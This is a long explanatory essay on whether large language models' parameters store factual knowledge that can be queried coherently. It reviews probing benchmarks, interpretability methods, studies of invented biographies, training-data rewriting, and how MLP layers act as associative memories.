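# Do the parameters of large language models store knowledge that can be queried coherently?

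## What would count as knowledge stored in parameters?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes what is likely to come next. Given the words "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", a good model puts most of its probability on "German". *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), which presents a browser tool for looking inside such models, explains that each run draws only on the text of the prompt and the model's parameters, the numbers fixed during training. The prompt does not contain the answer, so the parameters must supply it, and since 2019 many researchers have described them as a knowledge base. But a knowledge base does more than give right answers, and a network can arrive at right answers in ways that nobody would call looking something up.

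### From a prompt to the next word

A model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training sets through a very long series of small corrections. The model gets the opening of a passage and predicts the next word, and the training program then adjusts the parameters to make the actual next word slightly more probable. Pretraining repeats this over a large part of the internet. Fine-tuning, a shorter round of training on chosen examples, makes the model conversational. After that, the parameters normally stay fixed and are the same for every user and every question.

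Activations are the numbers that the model computes while it processes a particular input, and they last only until the run ends. If a fact about Merkel persists between questions, it persists in the parameters. While the model processes the sentence about her, whatever it has retrieved takes the form of activations.

The work goes as follows. The model splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words (one Llama model needs four tokens for "Colosseum"), and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer adds its output to the vector at a position instead of replacing it, and this running vector is the residual stream. Two kinds of component do the adding:

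- Attention heads copy information from earlier token positions to later ones, never the other way. The prediction comes from the vector at the last position alone, so by the time the model reaches "is", heads must have brought there both that the sentence concerns Merkel and that it concerns her mother tongue.
- MLP layers (the letters stand for multilayer perceptron) process one position at a time and hold most of the parameters. An MLP layer consists of neurons. Each neuron responds to a pattern in the incoming vector and adds a fixed vector of its own, in proportion to the strength of its response.

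For an incoming vector x, the output of an MLP layer is therefore a weighted sum:

MLP(x) = a₁(x)·v₁ + a₂(x)·v₂ + … + aₙ(x)·vₙ

Here aᵢ(x) is the activation of neuron i, and vᵢ is the fixed vector that the neuron adds, which is part of the parameters. A neuron could, for example, respond to Merkel's name and add a vector favouring "German". That would be a tidy way to store a fact, but the architecture does not require training to produce such a neuron.

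After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the last position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, then turns the scores into probabilities. The program picks a likely token, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

To test for many facts, researchers need them in a standard form, usually a fact triplet of subject, relation and object, such as (France, capital, Paris) or (Angela Merkel, native language, German). Public databases such as Wikidata contain many of these triplets.

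### Where the comparison came from

Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, compared language models to databases of facts and gave the field its vocabulary. At the time, building such a database from text required a series of programs to find the names, work out who they referred to and extract the relations, and errors accumulated from one step to the next. Petroni and colleagues proposed querying a language model directly instead. By their definition, a model knows the fact (Dante, born-in, Florence) if it correctly fills the blank in "Dante was born in ___".

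Their benchmark, LAMA, turned triplets into such sentences with one handwritten template per relation. Answers had to be single tokens, and each model ranked about 21,000 candidates for the blank. The best model was BERT-large, which has 340 million parameters and, unlike the models described above, uses the words on both sides of a blank. On 41 relations from Wikidata, its top-ranked answer was correct 32.3% of the time. A conventional extraction program scored 33.8%, but it was given sentences stating the facts and generous help in matching names. BERT-large scored 74.5% on one-to-one relations, such as capitals, and 24.3% on many-to-many relations. On a separate collection of facts about places and dates of birth and places of death, it scored 10.5%. Petroni and colleagues suggested that language models "might become a viable alternative" to databases extracted from text. They also warned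 that BERT might have learned which names occur together without learning what the sentences said.

Some of the correct answers could have been guesses. Always giving the most frequent answer for each relation would have scored 22% on the Wikidata questions. A name can also suggest the answer. In *E-BERT*, Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze (2019) asked BERT for the native language of two French-speaking actors. It answered French for Jean Marais but Italian for Daniel Ceccaldi, whose surname looks Italian. When they removed questions whose answers a name suggests or contains, such as who makes the Apple Watch, BERT-large's score on two of LAMA's collections fell from 30.6% to 23.0%. So if a model answers "German" for Angela Merkel, that is poor evidence that it has stored the fact, since a guess from her surname would give the same answer.

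Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, tested this further with questions on the same 41 relations, chosen so that every answer to a relation occurs equally often. The precision of BERT-large dropped from 30.4% to 16.5%. Its five most frequent answers per relation still made up 52% of its predictions, though the five most common correct answers now covered under 8% of the questions. They also found that "x was born in y" retrieved people's places of work far better (40.3%) than "x used to work in y" (11.0%), because the answers it most often produced happened to match the test's answers better. Kassner and Schütze (2019), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, added negations to LAMA's sentences or put an irrelevant word in front, as in "Talk? Birds can ___". BERT's accuracy dropped steeply under such changes, according to the review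 *Relational World Knowledge Representation in Contextual Language Models* (2021).

Cao and colleagues concluded that such models were guessing, with some guidance from the subject. That seems a little too strong. On their balanced dataset, a single fixed answer per relation would have scored under 2%, so the subject was guiding BERT a good deal, even if part of that guidance came from the subject's name. BERT is also tiny by present standards, and its scores are almost no evidence about the models people use now. With a model of any size, though, one correct answer fits a stored fact and a lucky inference equally well.

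### Four ways of looking for a fact

**Asking** is the method just described. A correct answer shows only that the model can produce the right word for that wording, not that its parameters hold this fact about this person. A wrong answer doesn't show that the fact is missing, either. Petroni and colleagues regarded their scores as a lower bound because another template sometimes succeeded where theirs had failed. A model can also have a fact encoded in its parameters without recalling it when asked.

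**Probing** examines a model's activations rather than its answers. A researcher runs the model on many sentences about people, records the activations, and trains a small classifier, the probe, to predict each person's mother tongue from them. Success shows that the information can be read from the activations, but not that the model uses it. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) stress that probes find correlations and recommend them only for generating hypotheses. The probe may even have learned to detect something else. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) report testing probes that seemed to detect whether a model took a statement to be true. Accuracy was above 80% on common facts, but fell to between 40% and 60%, about chance, when they added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the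 capital of France".

**Activation patching** changes a model's activations to test whether the model uses the information in them. An experimenter runs a second prompt, "The mother tongue of Emmanuel Macron is", and saves the activations, then runs the Merkel prompt with the activations at one layer and position replaced by the saved ones. If the answer changes to "French", the saved activations carried enough of the difference between the two people to change the answer. This does not show that the fact is stored at that layer and position, because activations at any layer already depend on earlier layers. Patching also cannot detect whatever the two prompts have in common. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Swapping activations between these prompts finds components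 that distinguish the two politicians but misses any that make the answer a country.

**Ablation** switches a component off, usually by setting its output to zero or to its average. If the answer "German" disappears, the component was necessary for that answer to that prompt. But it may not store the fact, since it might instead help the model process English or recognise that the sentence calls for a language. A null result can also mislead. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup components that take over when the usual one fails, in one measurement making up for about 70% of the loss. Ablation has one advantage over probing for studying storage. Zeroing a neuron's output has the same effect as zeroing its parameters, so ablation provides evidence about the weights themselves, whereas a probe reads only the activations from a given run.

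### What a database guarantees

In a well-designed database, every query about a fact draws on a single source of truth. In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) judge language models by this principle from the database literature, which goes back to Codd's 1970 paper on relational databases. By this standard, "What is the capital of France?" and "The capital of France is ___" should both lead to the same record. If there is no record, the query should return nothing. If somebody corrects the record, every later query should return the corrected value, because there is no second copy to become outdated.

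Coherence and accuracy are separate, and a model could do well on one and badly on the other. For example, a database with the wrong capital for France will return the same wrong answer every time, which is inaccurate but counts towards coherence.

Carried over to a language model, the guarantees become tests:

- The answer should stay the same across wordings, across task formats (an open question, multiple choice, true-or-false), across directions (from France to Paris and from Paris to France) and across languages.
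- Facts should combine. A model that can place the Kharga Oasis in Egypt and name Cairo as Egypt's capital should be able to name the capital of the country where the oasis lies.
- Changes should carry through. If someone alters the parameters so that the Eiffel Tower stands in Rome, the model should also put it in Italy.
- Where nothing is stored, the model should say that it does not know. Asked for the mother tongue of a person who never existed, it should not supply one.

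It seems fair to hold a model to the first of these, even though databases also depend on exact wording. Petroni and colleagues pointed out that if a relation is stored as "works-for" and the user types "is-working-for", the database gets nothing right. But the database then returns nothing, so the user can see that the query went wrong. A language model given an awkward wording returns a different answer that is just as fluent as the first, so the user gets no such warning. Much of the appeal of querying a model in ordinary language was also that nobody would need to learn the approved phrase.

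Even a database can fail the third test. If it stores the tower's city and country in two separate fields and someone corrects only one, the fields will contradict each other. Designers avoid this by storing each fact once and deriving the rest. Training on text doesn't force a model to store each fact only once, and Elhelo and colleagues found that models use partly different parameters for the same fact in different task formats.

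### Belief and knowledge

Some critics object that a language model cannot know or believe anything because it only predicts sequences of words. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses what a system was trained to do with how it does it. Natural selection favoured human ancestors for leaving descendants, yet people track the truth about many things because doing so helped their ancestors reproduce. Tracking the truth might likewise help a network predict text. Whether a network does track the truth is an empirical question, and they propose four conditions that an internal representation should meet, each to some degree, before anyone treats it as a belief.

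*Accuracy* requires the representation to be mostly right where the model ought to be right, because otherwise it could not explain the model's success. *Coherence* requires it to be consistent under logic and rephrasing, so that "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" are both represented as true or both as false. *Uniformity* requires that the same way of reading the representation work across subjects, such as cities and numbers. *Use* requires the model to rely on the representation when producing text. If researchers change the representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" from true to false, the model's advice for a rainy day should get worse.

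No single condition is enough. A representation of what most Westerners believe would be coherent, and it would also be accurate on any list of settled facts. Uniformity seems the hardest condition to meet in practice. Herrmann and Levinstein cite work by Marks and Tegmark in which the direction that separates true from false activations seemed to differ even between positive and negative statements about cities. They treat uniformity as partly a convenience for the researcher, who needs to know where to look. Uniformity also concerns how a model marks sentences it is reading as "true", which differs from storing a record from which it can produce "German", and a model might do either without the other.

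*Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar et al., 2024) starts from knowledge instead of belief and translates five definitions from philosophy into conditions on a model. One definition treats knowledge as a basic state that can't be defined by any combination of belief and justification. For a model, this becomes having a statement in its "knowledge bank", which is the closest of the five conditions to a database. This definition was the least popular in the paper's survey of 105 people, mostly philosophers and computer scientists, and 84% of the philosophers disagreed with it. Of two more popular definitions, one requires a justification, which for a model might be a sound chain of reasoning or a training text that states the fact. The other requires that the model hold the belief purely out of concern for truth, and how to test that in a network is an open question.

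Work on language models has loosely followed two definitions of knowledge. Under the strict definition, a model knows a statement if the statement is true, the model is confident of it and of everything that follows from it, and the model accepts nothing that contradicts it. The pragmatic definition requires this only with high probability and only for relevant consequences. Completing a single fill-in-the-blank sentence is not enough under either definition. Fierro and colleagues illustrate the difference between the two with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model. The model affirmed that platypuses are mammals and that they have fur, but it also answered that platypuses lay eggs and that mammals do not. Under the strict definition, it therefore does not know that platypuses are mammals. It does know this under the pragmatic definition, because "mammals do not lay eggs" is true of nearly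 all mammals.

The strict definition would deny this knowledge to most people, who say the same about mammals but know that the platypus is an exception. The pragmatic definition is the more sensible measure for a model, and it is close to what the database tests require. Those tests also require a model to give no answer where nothing is stored, which none of the five definitions includes because they all concern what a knower gets right.

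## How does training on text produce facts that can be asked for?

Pretraining only rewards a model for predicting the next token well. That is enough to make the model store a great many facts, but it doesn't guarantee that a question will retrieve them. Whether it does depends largely on how many different ways the training text states each fact.

### Why prediction rewards storing facts

For every token, the training program computes a loss of −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose a biography of an invented woman, Anya Briar Forger, reaches the words "She spent her early years in", and the people in such biographies come in equal numbers from 200 cities, each named by a single token. A model with perfect English but no information about Anya can at best give each city a probability of 1/200, so its loss on the city is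 log₂ 200, or about 7.6 bits. If the parameters connect Anya to Princeton, where she grew up, the loss falls to almost zero. Better grammar can't remove those 7.6 bits, so training on each text about Anya pushes the parameters a little further towards storing where she grew up.

*How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) defines a no-knowledge baseline as the loss of a model that has learned how common each value of an attribute is, but not which person has which value. This loss equals the entropy of the attribute, H = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a), where p(a) is the frequency of value a. A model that beats this baseline on people from its training data must have stored something about them individually.

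However, the loss only measures predictions at particular places in particular texts. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, point out that a model could complete "Abraham Lincoln was born in" correctly and still be unable to answer "Which city was Abraham Lincoln born in?" A model trained on the internet may also answer the question only because the same question appeared in its training data. Searching the data can't rule this out, since the question might appear there in French or in broken English. Allen-Zhu and Li therefore used invented texts about invented people.

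### A hundred thousand invented people

They generated 100,000 people with unique names and six attributes each: birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and work city. They drew the attributes at random, except that the employer determined the work city. Each biography had six sentences, one per attribute, with each sentence drawn from about 50 templates. In the basic version, each person had one biography, and the attributes always came in the same order.

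Allen-Zhu and Li next trained a small model with the GPT-2 architecture (124 million parameters) from scratch on the biographies alone, going through them 540 times. They then fine-tuned it on questions such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?" for half of the people and tested it on the other half, counting only exact answers as correct. Its training had therefore included the biographies of everyone in the test, and the same kinds of question about 50,000 other people.

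The model failed almost completely. It could predict the first token of each attribute in the biographies more than 99% of the time, and after full fine-tuning it was close to perfect on the people whose questions it had been trained on, but it scored 9.7% on the others. More than half of its correct answers about those others were birth dates, which always came right after the name and which it got right 33% of the time. A model with 682 million parameters also failed after 1,350 passes through the data.

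Changing the biographies made an enormous difference:

| Pretraining text for each person | Correct answers about people in the test half |
|---|---|
| One biography, fixed order | 9.7% |
| One biography, random order | 4.4% |
| The same six sentences in five different orders | 70% |
| Five biographies in different words, fixed order | 41% |
| Five biographies in different words and orders | 96.6% |
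| One biography, fixed order, with questions about half of the people mixed into pretraining | 86.6% |

Repeating the full name in every sentence instead of writing "she" also helped. Translating the biographies into French raised accuracy to about 40%.

The method in the last row of the table needs no rewriting, but the model learned in an odd order. It first learned the answers to the practice questions, then used them to memorise the same people's biographies, and only much later began to answer questions about everyone else. Allen-Zhu and Li compare this to studying to pass the test. The method also required a training mix in which 80% of the entries were questions and answers. For comparison, the original Llama model got 2% of its training tokens from Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site.

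### What the attribute attaches to

Five versions of a biography work much better than hundreds of readings of one because a model trained on a single version can learn to predict a fact from the details that precede it rather than from the name alone. In the basic biographies, the employer comes fifth, so the text has already given Anya's name, birth date, birth city, university and major before the model has to predict "Meta Platforms". There are 67,200 possible birth dates and 200 birth cities, so date and city together nearly always identify one person without the name. A model can reduce its loss to almost zero by storing "born on October 2, 1996 in Princeton, therefore employed at Meta". It then can't use that association to answer a question that gives only the name, because the date and city are missing.

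To test this, Allen-Zhu and Li ran the pretrained model on biographies and trained probes to predict all six attributes from the last layer's activations at six positions, each just before one attribute. When the model had been pretrained on one biography per person, a probe for the employer was about 2% accurate until the position just before the employer's name, where its accuracy rose to nearly 100%. When the model had been pretrained on five reworded and reordered biographies per person, probes predicted all six attributes almost perfectly from the earliest position, before the text had mentioned any of them.

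A second kind of probe used activations from a sentence that contained only the person's name. Across many models trained separately on different versions of the data, its accuracy closely followed the accuracy of the fine-tuned model's answers. This pattern is much better evidence that a model uses the information than a single successful probe would be. The failures are also informative, because the probe could not recover the employer from the name even though Allen-Zhu and Li let it slightly adjust the model's input vectors.

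Rewording helps because it makes clues other than the name unreliable. If the birth date sometimes comes after the employer, only the name is always available to predict the employer. In another dataset, Allen-Zhu and Li shuffled the facts within each biography but always put the birth date before the birth city. Probes then recovered the city far better once the date had appeared, so the model had again tied part of the fact to the date instead of the name.

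Training a model to fill in blanks, as BERT is trained, did not solve the problem. The model did well on birth dates and majors but poorly on the other attributes. The most useful clue for filling in a hidden "Bellevue" is the "WA" right next to it, so the model could learn to fill in the city without connecting it to the person.

The problem also occurs in large models with ordinary pretraining, though it is far milder than the near-total failure of the small model trained only on biographies. In *Enhancing Elusive Clues in Knowledge Learning by Contrasting Attention of Language Models*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) continued training ordinary pretrained models on biographies that gave five attributes in a fixed order. Llama 3 70B then correctly answered 98% of questions about birth dates and 95% about birth cities, but 36% about universities, 73% about majors and 66% about employers.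 Llama 3 8B's accuracy fell from 82% on birth dates to 9% on employers. When they changed the order of the attributes, accuracy still declined with distance from the name. The attention heads mostly drew on nearby words and the other attributes, and hardly at all on the name.

Part of the reason may be that a large model's training data already covers millions of people. Allen-Zhu and Li added 100,000 "celebrities", each with five varied biographies, to the pretraining data, and left everyone else with one biography each. They then fine-tuned the model on questions about the celebrities only. Accuracy on the people with one biography rose from 4.4% to 86.8%, although their biographies had not changed. With more natural biographies, written by a Llama model, it rose from 10.0% to 76.3%. Apparently, training on the celebrities led the model to link attributes to names for everyone else too.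 General text from Wikipedia and books did not have this effect, so only texts of a similar form seem to help. Facts in an unusual kind of document, such as a table of chemical suppliers, might not benefit.

A pretrained model that can answer a direct question about a new fact may not be able to do much else with it. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, taught the open model Qwen3 invented facts, such as that the metal Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. They then asked questions that required using the fact, such as how to make solid Zorvathine liquid, alongside simpler ones. They graded each answer twice, once for whether it stated the relevant fact and once for whether it answered the question. After training on the same statement in two fixed formats, the first score was 26 to 28 points higher than the second.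 Training on 24 varied examples narrowed the gap to 3 or 4 points. Some of those examples spelled out consequences of the fact, which might have given the model the answers, but 24 varied prompts that only asked for the fact still cut the gap from 27.4 to 5.4 points.

### Phases of learning

Zucchet and colleagues used similar biographies to follow learning as it happened. They never repeated a biography, and they tested the model on each person with sentence templates it had not seen used for that person, so reciting a memorised sentence would not have helped. Their standard model had eight layers and 44 million parameters.

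The model learned in three phases. Very early on, it learned which cities and universities were common, and its loss fell to the level expected without any knowledge of specific people. The loss then stayed there for a long time. The model began to connect people with their attributes only after this plateau. The length of the plateau grew almost in proportion to the number of people, and the same three phases appeared with other model sizes, learning rates and batch sizes.

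The model's attention heads were changing during the plateau. For the model to associate an employer with a name, the correction after a wrong prediction has to reach the name's positions in the text, and it can do so only if attention already links those positions to the one where the prediction is made. Zucchet and colleagues tested this by saving one model's attention patterns at various points in training and forcing a new model to use them from the start. With patterns from after the plateau, the new model had no plateau. This suggests that a model first has to learn attention patterns for retrieving facts about people and can then store those facts much faster.

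When some people appeared far more often than others in the training data, the plateau became shorter, but the model then learned the rare people more slowly because it saw less of them. When training time was short or the population large, somewhat uneven data left the model with more knowledge at the end than even data did. Starting with a small group of people and switching to everyone later worked better still. This would also explain some of the celebrity effect, since training on frequent people helps build mechanisms that then work for rare ones.

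It is less clear how far the plateau carries over to ordinary pretraining, because a large model presumably learns to look up names long before it is trained on most of the facts in its corpus. *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026) recounts an experiment by Chang and colleagues (2024), who inserted invented facts into a pretraining run at intervals. The model learned a little from each exposure and then forgot some of it. In *LMEnt* (2025), which tracked facts through pretraining, models acquired facts fastest in the last stretch of training, even though the parameter updates were smallest then. These results show gradual learning and forgetting, with no sudden point at which a model acquires its knowledge.

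The model began producing false answers at the same time as true ones. During the plateau, its predictions about people absent from the training data were reasonable and spread across many possible answers. As soon as it began to recall facts about people in the training data, it also began to make confident, wrong predictions about unseen people. It was less confident about unseen people than about those in the training data, so its activations might still contain a usable sign that an answer is unreliable. But training did not reward the model for withholding answers about unseen people. This makes it a poor database, because a database should not invent records as it fills up.

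Adding people later was hard too. When Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned the model on new people, its knowledge of the old ones collapsed within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Mixing in old biographies only partly prevented this. The attention patterns stayed almost the same throughout, and a toy network without attention showed the same collapse, which suggests that the damage occurred in the MLP layers.

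The wording of training text also affects how well a model retains facts as it learns new ones. O'Neill and colleagues taught Qwen3 twenty facts one after another. At the end, it correctly answered 1% of questions about the first nineteen if they had taught every fact as a repeated statement, and 46% if they had used varied examples. In a further experiment, they taught the model one fact and then ten others. It still correctly answered 44% to 48% of questions about the original fact if they had taught the later facts with varied examples, but only 8% to 9% if they had used repeated statements. The wording of the original fact made no clear difference. Apparently, teaching a new fact as a repeated statement does more damage to facts the model learned earlier than teaching it with varied examples.

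### Recognising a fact before producing it

A model can have partly learned a fact. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) fine-tuned eight open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on 150 invented facts, each stated in ten differently worded sentences. One was that Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. After each pass through the data, they asked the models to produce the answer ("What is the cure for Blue Striped Axzazari disease?") and to judge a proposed one ("Is Hoibalbali the cure for Blue Striped Axzazari disease?"). Half of the judging score came from rejecting wrong proposals, so a model that always answered yes would score 50%.

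All eight models learned to recognise right answers before they learned to produce them. For a while, a model could tell right answers from wrong ones well above chance but produced almost no right answers. More training usually closed this gap, though it never closed in Phi-4 Mini, one of the smallest models. The training loss fell smoothly throughout, so a developer who watched only the loss would not notice the gap. When Davidson and colleagues then trained the models on unrelated facts, the ability to produce the learned answers collapsed, while the ability to recognise them declined more slowly and levelled off higher. When they rewrote a learned fact with a new answer, the models produced the new answer but often accepted both the old and the new.

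Judging a statement about Hoibalbali is probably easier than producing the name because the model only has to choose between yes and no, and even a weak association between Hoibalbali and the disease can decide that choice. To produce the name, the model has to give the right token a higher probability than every other token in its vocabulary, several times in a row.

Davidson and colleagues also tested GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 on stock prices, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. They could not see the training data, so they used the date and kind of event as a rough measure of how much text covered each fact. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the correct score half of the time, accepted a correct score 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time. The gap between producing and recognising scores is smaller than these percentages suggest,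 because random guessing would get half of the judgements right but almost no scores. The pattern across dates and topics is more convincing. The models could neither produce nor recognise facts with little coverage, could only recognise those with more, and could do both for those with plenty. They could not do both for lottery numbers from any year.

A database that can confirm that Hoibalbali is the cure can also supply the name when asked for the cure. A language model needs different amounts of training to do each, so whether it "has" a fact can depend on which ability a test measures.

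### Filtering, copying and rewriting real text

The internet tends to have several separately written biographies of a famous person. An obscure person may have only one page, perhaps with many copies. How a model learns these facts then depends on how developers prepare the corpus.

Developers discard most of the web text they collect before training a model on it. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports that DCLM-Baseline, a widely used training set, keeps 2.1% of its original web text after removing duplicates and pages that a classifier rates as low quality. The paper also questions whether junk text harms models as much as people assume, although junk may take up some of a model's capacity for facts. Filters can remove facts along with the junk. According to *CuraWeb* (2026), a standard rule that discards pages with too few alphabetic characters also discards scientific pages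 full of formulas. Its developers lowered the required share of alphabetic characters from 80% to 26% and halved the minimum page length to 25 words to keep short, useful passages. Such rules can determine whether a model sees a fact that only a few pages mention.

Developers can also deliberately leave a subject out of the training text. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models on a corpus without text about a hazardous area of biology. The models lacked much of that knowledge but did as well as an unfiltered model on other subjects. They also remained hard to teach the subject afterwards. But they could use the information when the prompt contained it. Filtering had mainly prevented the models from storing the facts, and they could still read and reason about the subject.

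*Merlin* (2026) cites measurements by Lee and colleagues (2022), who found that exact duplicates made up 6.7% of the web corpus C4 and 18.6% of the news corpus RealNews, and that removing duplicates cut verbatim memorisation about tenfold. Deduplication probably reduces factual recall only a little, because a model trained on the same biography 540 times mostly gets better at reciting it. Near-duplicates tend to survive deduplication, as *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) notes, but they may not be much better than exact copies, since changing two words in a press release won't teach a model to retrieve its facts from a different cue. In work that *Merlin* also cites, near-duplicates contributed to memorisation at about 0.8 times the rate of exact ones.

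Allen-Zhu and Li recommended rewriting rare but important texts before pretraining, and some developers have since done so. In the technical report *Kimi K2* (2025), the Kimi Team say they had a language model restate texts in various styles and from various perspectives, and checked that the meaning stayed the same. They tested this on an early version of the K2 model with SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions chosen to be hard for language models. The model answered 23.8% of the questions correctly after ten passes through the original Wikipedia text, 27.4% after ten passes through one rephrased version, and 28.9% after one pass through each of ten rephrased versions.

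The results are in the predicted order, but the five-point gain is much smaller than the jump from 9.7% to 96.6%. The early model had presumably already been trained on other texts containing many of these facts and had learned to look up names, which left less room for improvement. In practice, the Kimi Team rephrased each of their large collections at most twice, and they list errors introduced by rewriting as an open problem.

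In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025) got much larger gains by going beyond paraphrase. A model reads a document, proposes ways of studying it (a timeline, a quiz, links to related facts) and writes new training text in each of these ways. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on material from the Wikipedia pages that can answer 3,449 SimpleQA questions, then tested it on those questions. Each method of generating new text produced about 4 billion words.

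| Training text | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No further training | 7.4% |
| Original pages, repeated | 15.9% |
| Paraphrases | 25.7% |
| Generated questions and answers | 47.9% |
| Active Reading | 66.3% |

The model got its best result when it was told what kind of test to prepare for, but it still scored 63.3% without that information. The generated questions covered slightly more of the answers than Active Reading's texts did, so coverage doesn't explain why Active Reading did better. Its texts were more varied, whereas paraphrasing stopped helping early, probably because there are only so many ways to paraphrase a page. Lin and colleagues found a link between variety and recall. This doesn't quite prove that variety was the cause, but it fits well with the invented biographies, where Allen-Zhu and Li varied the wording and order and kept the facts the same.

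Lin and colleagues' 66.3% is also slightly higher than the 65.9% that the untrained model scored with the right pages in its prompt. This comparison makes the method look better than it is, because the untrained model was not very good at answering questions. A 70-billion-parameter model trained to follow instructions scored 90.6% with the pages in its prompt.

The pages in this test made up only about 0.1% of Wikipedia. When Lin and colleagues added 16 times as many other pages, recall of the original facts dropped substantially, and they had to raise the learning rate and mix in a lot of ordinary pretraining text to recover it. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens of rewritten text covering all of Wikipedia. Its score on the full SimpleQA rose from 7.3% to 23.5%, compared with 17.1% for a Llama model fifty times its size. The same method had scored far higher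 when there were only a thousandth as many pages to learn.

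## How can weights store facts, and how many can they hold?

The model that Lin and colleagues trained on all of Wikipedia may have had too few parameters to store the facts, or it may have seen each fact too rarely. To judge which is more likely, it helps to know how parameters can store a fact and how many each fact requires.

### Two facts in one matrix

A matrix is a grid of numbers, and nearly all of a model's parameters belong to one. Since at least 1972, when Teuvo Kohonen published on the subject, researchers have known how to make a matrix work as an associative memory, which returns one item when given the item that goes with it. Each fact needs two vectors: a key for the thing asked about (France) and a value for the answer (Paris). With Japan and Tokyo as a second fact, the matrix is

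W = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ

The small T marks a transposed vector, one written as a row instead of a column. Multiplying a column v by a row k gives a grid whose entry in row i and column j is the i-th number of v times the j-th number of k. To look something up, multiply W by a query vector x:

Wx = v₁(k₁·x) + v₂(k₂·x)

The dot product k·x multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. For vectors of length 1, it is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. Each value is therefore weighted by how well its key matches the query.

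Let the keys be (1, 0) for France and (0, 1) for Japan, and the values (0.6, 0.8) for Paris and (−0.8, 0.6) for Tokyo. W then has the rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6). Multiplying W by France's key gives (0.6, 0.8), which is exactly the value for Paris.

If Japan's key moves to (0.28, 0.96), it overlaps slightly with France's, and their dot product is 0.28. The rebuilt W has the rows (0.376, −0.768) and (0.968, 0.576), and the query for France returns (0.376, 0.968), which is Paris plus 0.28 times Tokyo. The output doesn't have to match Paris exactly, because a language model scores every candidate by its dot product with the output and gives the highest-scoring one the most probability. Paris scores 1 and Tokyo 0.28, so the answer is still right, but the margin has fallen from 1 to 0.72. The unwanted 0.28 is called interference, or cross-talk.

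Two dimensions have room for only two perpendicular keys. A model's vectors have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, where random vectors are nearly perpendicular. The dot product of two random vectors of length 1 in d dimensions is typically about 1/√d. Each other fact in the matrix changes a candidate's score by the dot product of two keys times the dot product of two values, or about 1/d. Because some changes are positive and some negative, F facts together change the score by about √F/d. With 1,000 dimensions and 10,000 facts, that is 0.1, compared with 1 for the right answer. The matrix can therefore hold many more facts than it has dimensions, but every number in it now helps to store every fact.

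Such a matrix has faults as a database. Suppose Brazil's key is (0.8, 0.6) and nobody has stored anything about Brazil. The first version of W still returns 0.8 times Paris plus 0.6 times Tokyo, so Paris gets the highest score. That score is a little low, which could serve as a warning, but choosing the highest score ignores it. The same matrix also can't be read backwards, from capital to country. Multiplying that W by Paris gives (−0.28, 0.96), which is much closer to Japan's key than to France's.

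### MLP layers as key-value memories

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* that an MLP layer's weighted sum has almost the same form. The value is the fixed vector vᵢ that a neuron adds, and its weight is the neuron's activation f(x·kᵢ), where the key kᵢ is also a parameter vector. The function f silences neurons whose keys don't match the input, which it did in the model they studied by turning negative numbers into zero.

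"Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories" examined a random sample of 160 of the 65,536 neurons in a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles. For each neuron, graduate students looked for patterns in the 25 sentence beginnings that activated it most. They found at least one pattern for every neuron and 3.6 on average. In the lower layers, the patterns were mostly superficial, such as ending in the word "substitutes". In the higher layers, they tended to concern meaning, such as a range of times or a mention of television shows.

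These are kinds of text, not facts about anyone, and the values matched the keys only loosely. Geva and colleagues compared the word that each neuron's value ranked highest with the word that came next in the text that activated the neuron most. In the first ten layers, the two almost never matched. In the upper layers, the match rate rose to 3.5%, which is low but far above chance (0.0004%). A typical input also activated hundreds of neurons per layer, and in at least 68% of cases, the layer's top word was not the top word of any of its neurons.

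So any MLP layer has the form of a key-value memory, but that doesn't mean each neuron holds one fact. The facts in the matrix W also share the same numbers.

### Writing facts in by formula

If an MLP layer is a kind of associative memory, we should be able to write facts into it without training. In *MLPs are Hebbians*, Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this for gated MLP layers, the type most current models use. They count a set of facts as stored if the layer's output for each key has a higher dot product with the right value than with any other.

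They fill two matrices, A and G, with random numbers. These turn each key k into a new and usually longer vector φ(k), made by multiplying Ak and Gk entry by entry. The third matrix, B, follows the recipe for W, with φ(k) in place of k:

B = v₁φ(k₁)ᵀ + v₂φ(k₂)ᵀ + …

Applying φ to the keys reduces interference. The dot product of φ(k₁) and φ(k₂) is roughly the square of the dot product of k₁ and k₂, so an overlap of 0.28 shrinks to about 0.08 while a perfect match stays at 1. The approximation improves as the layer gets more neurons.

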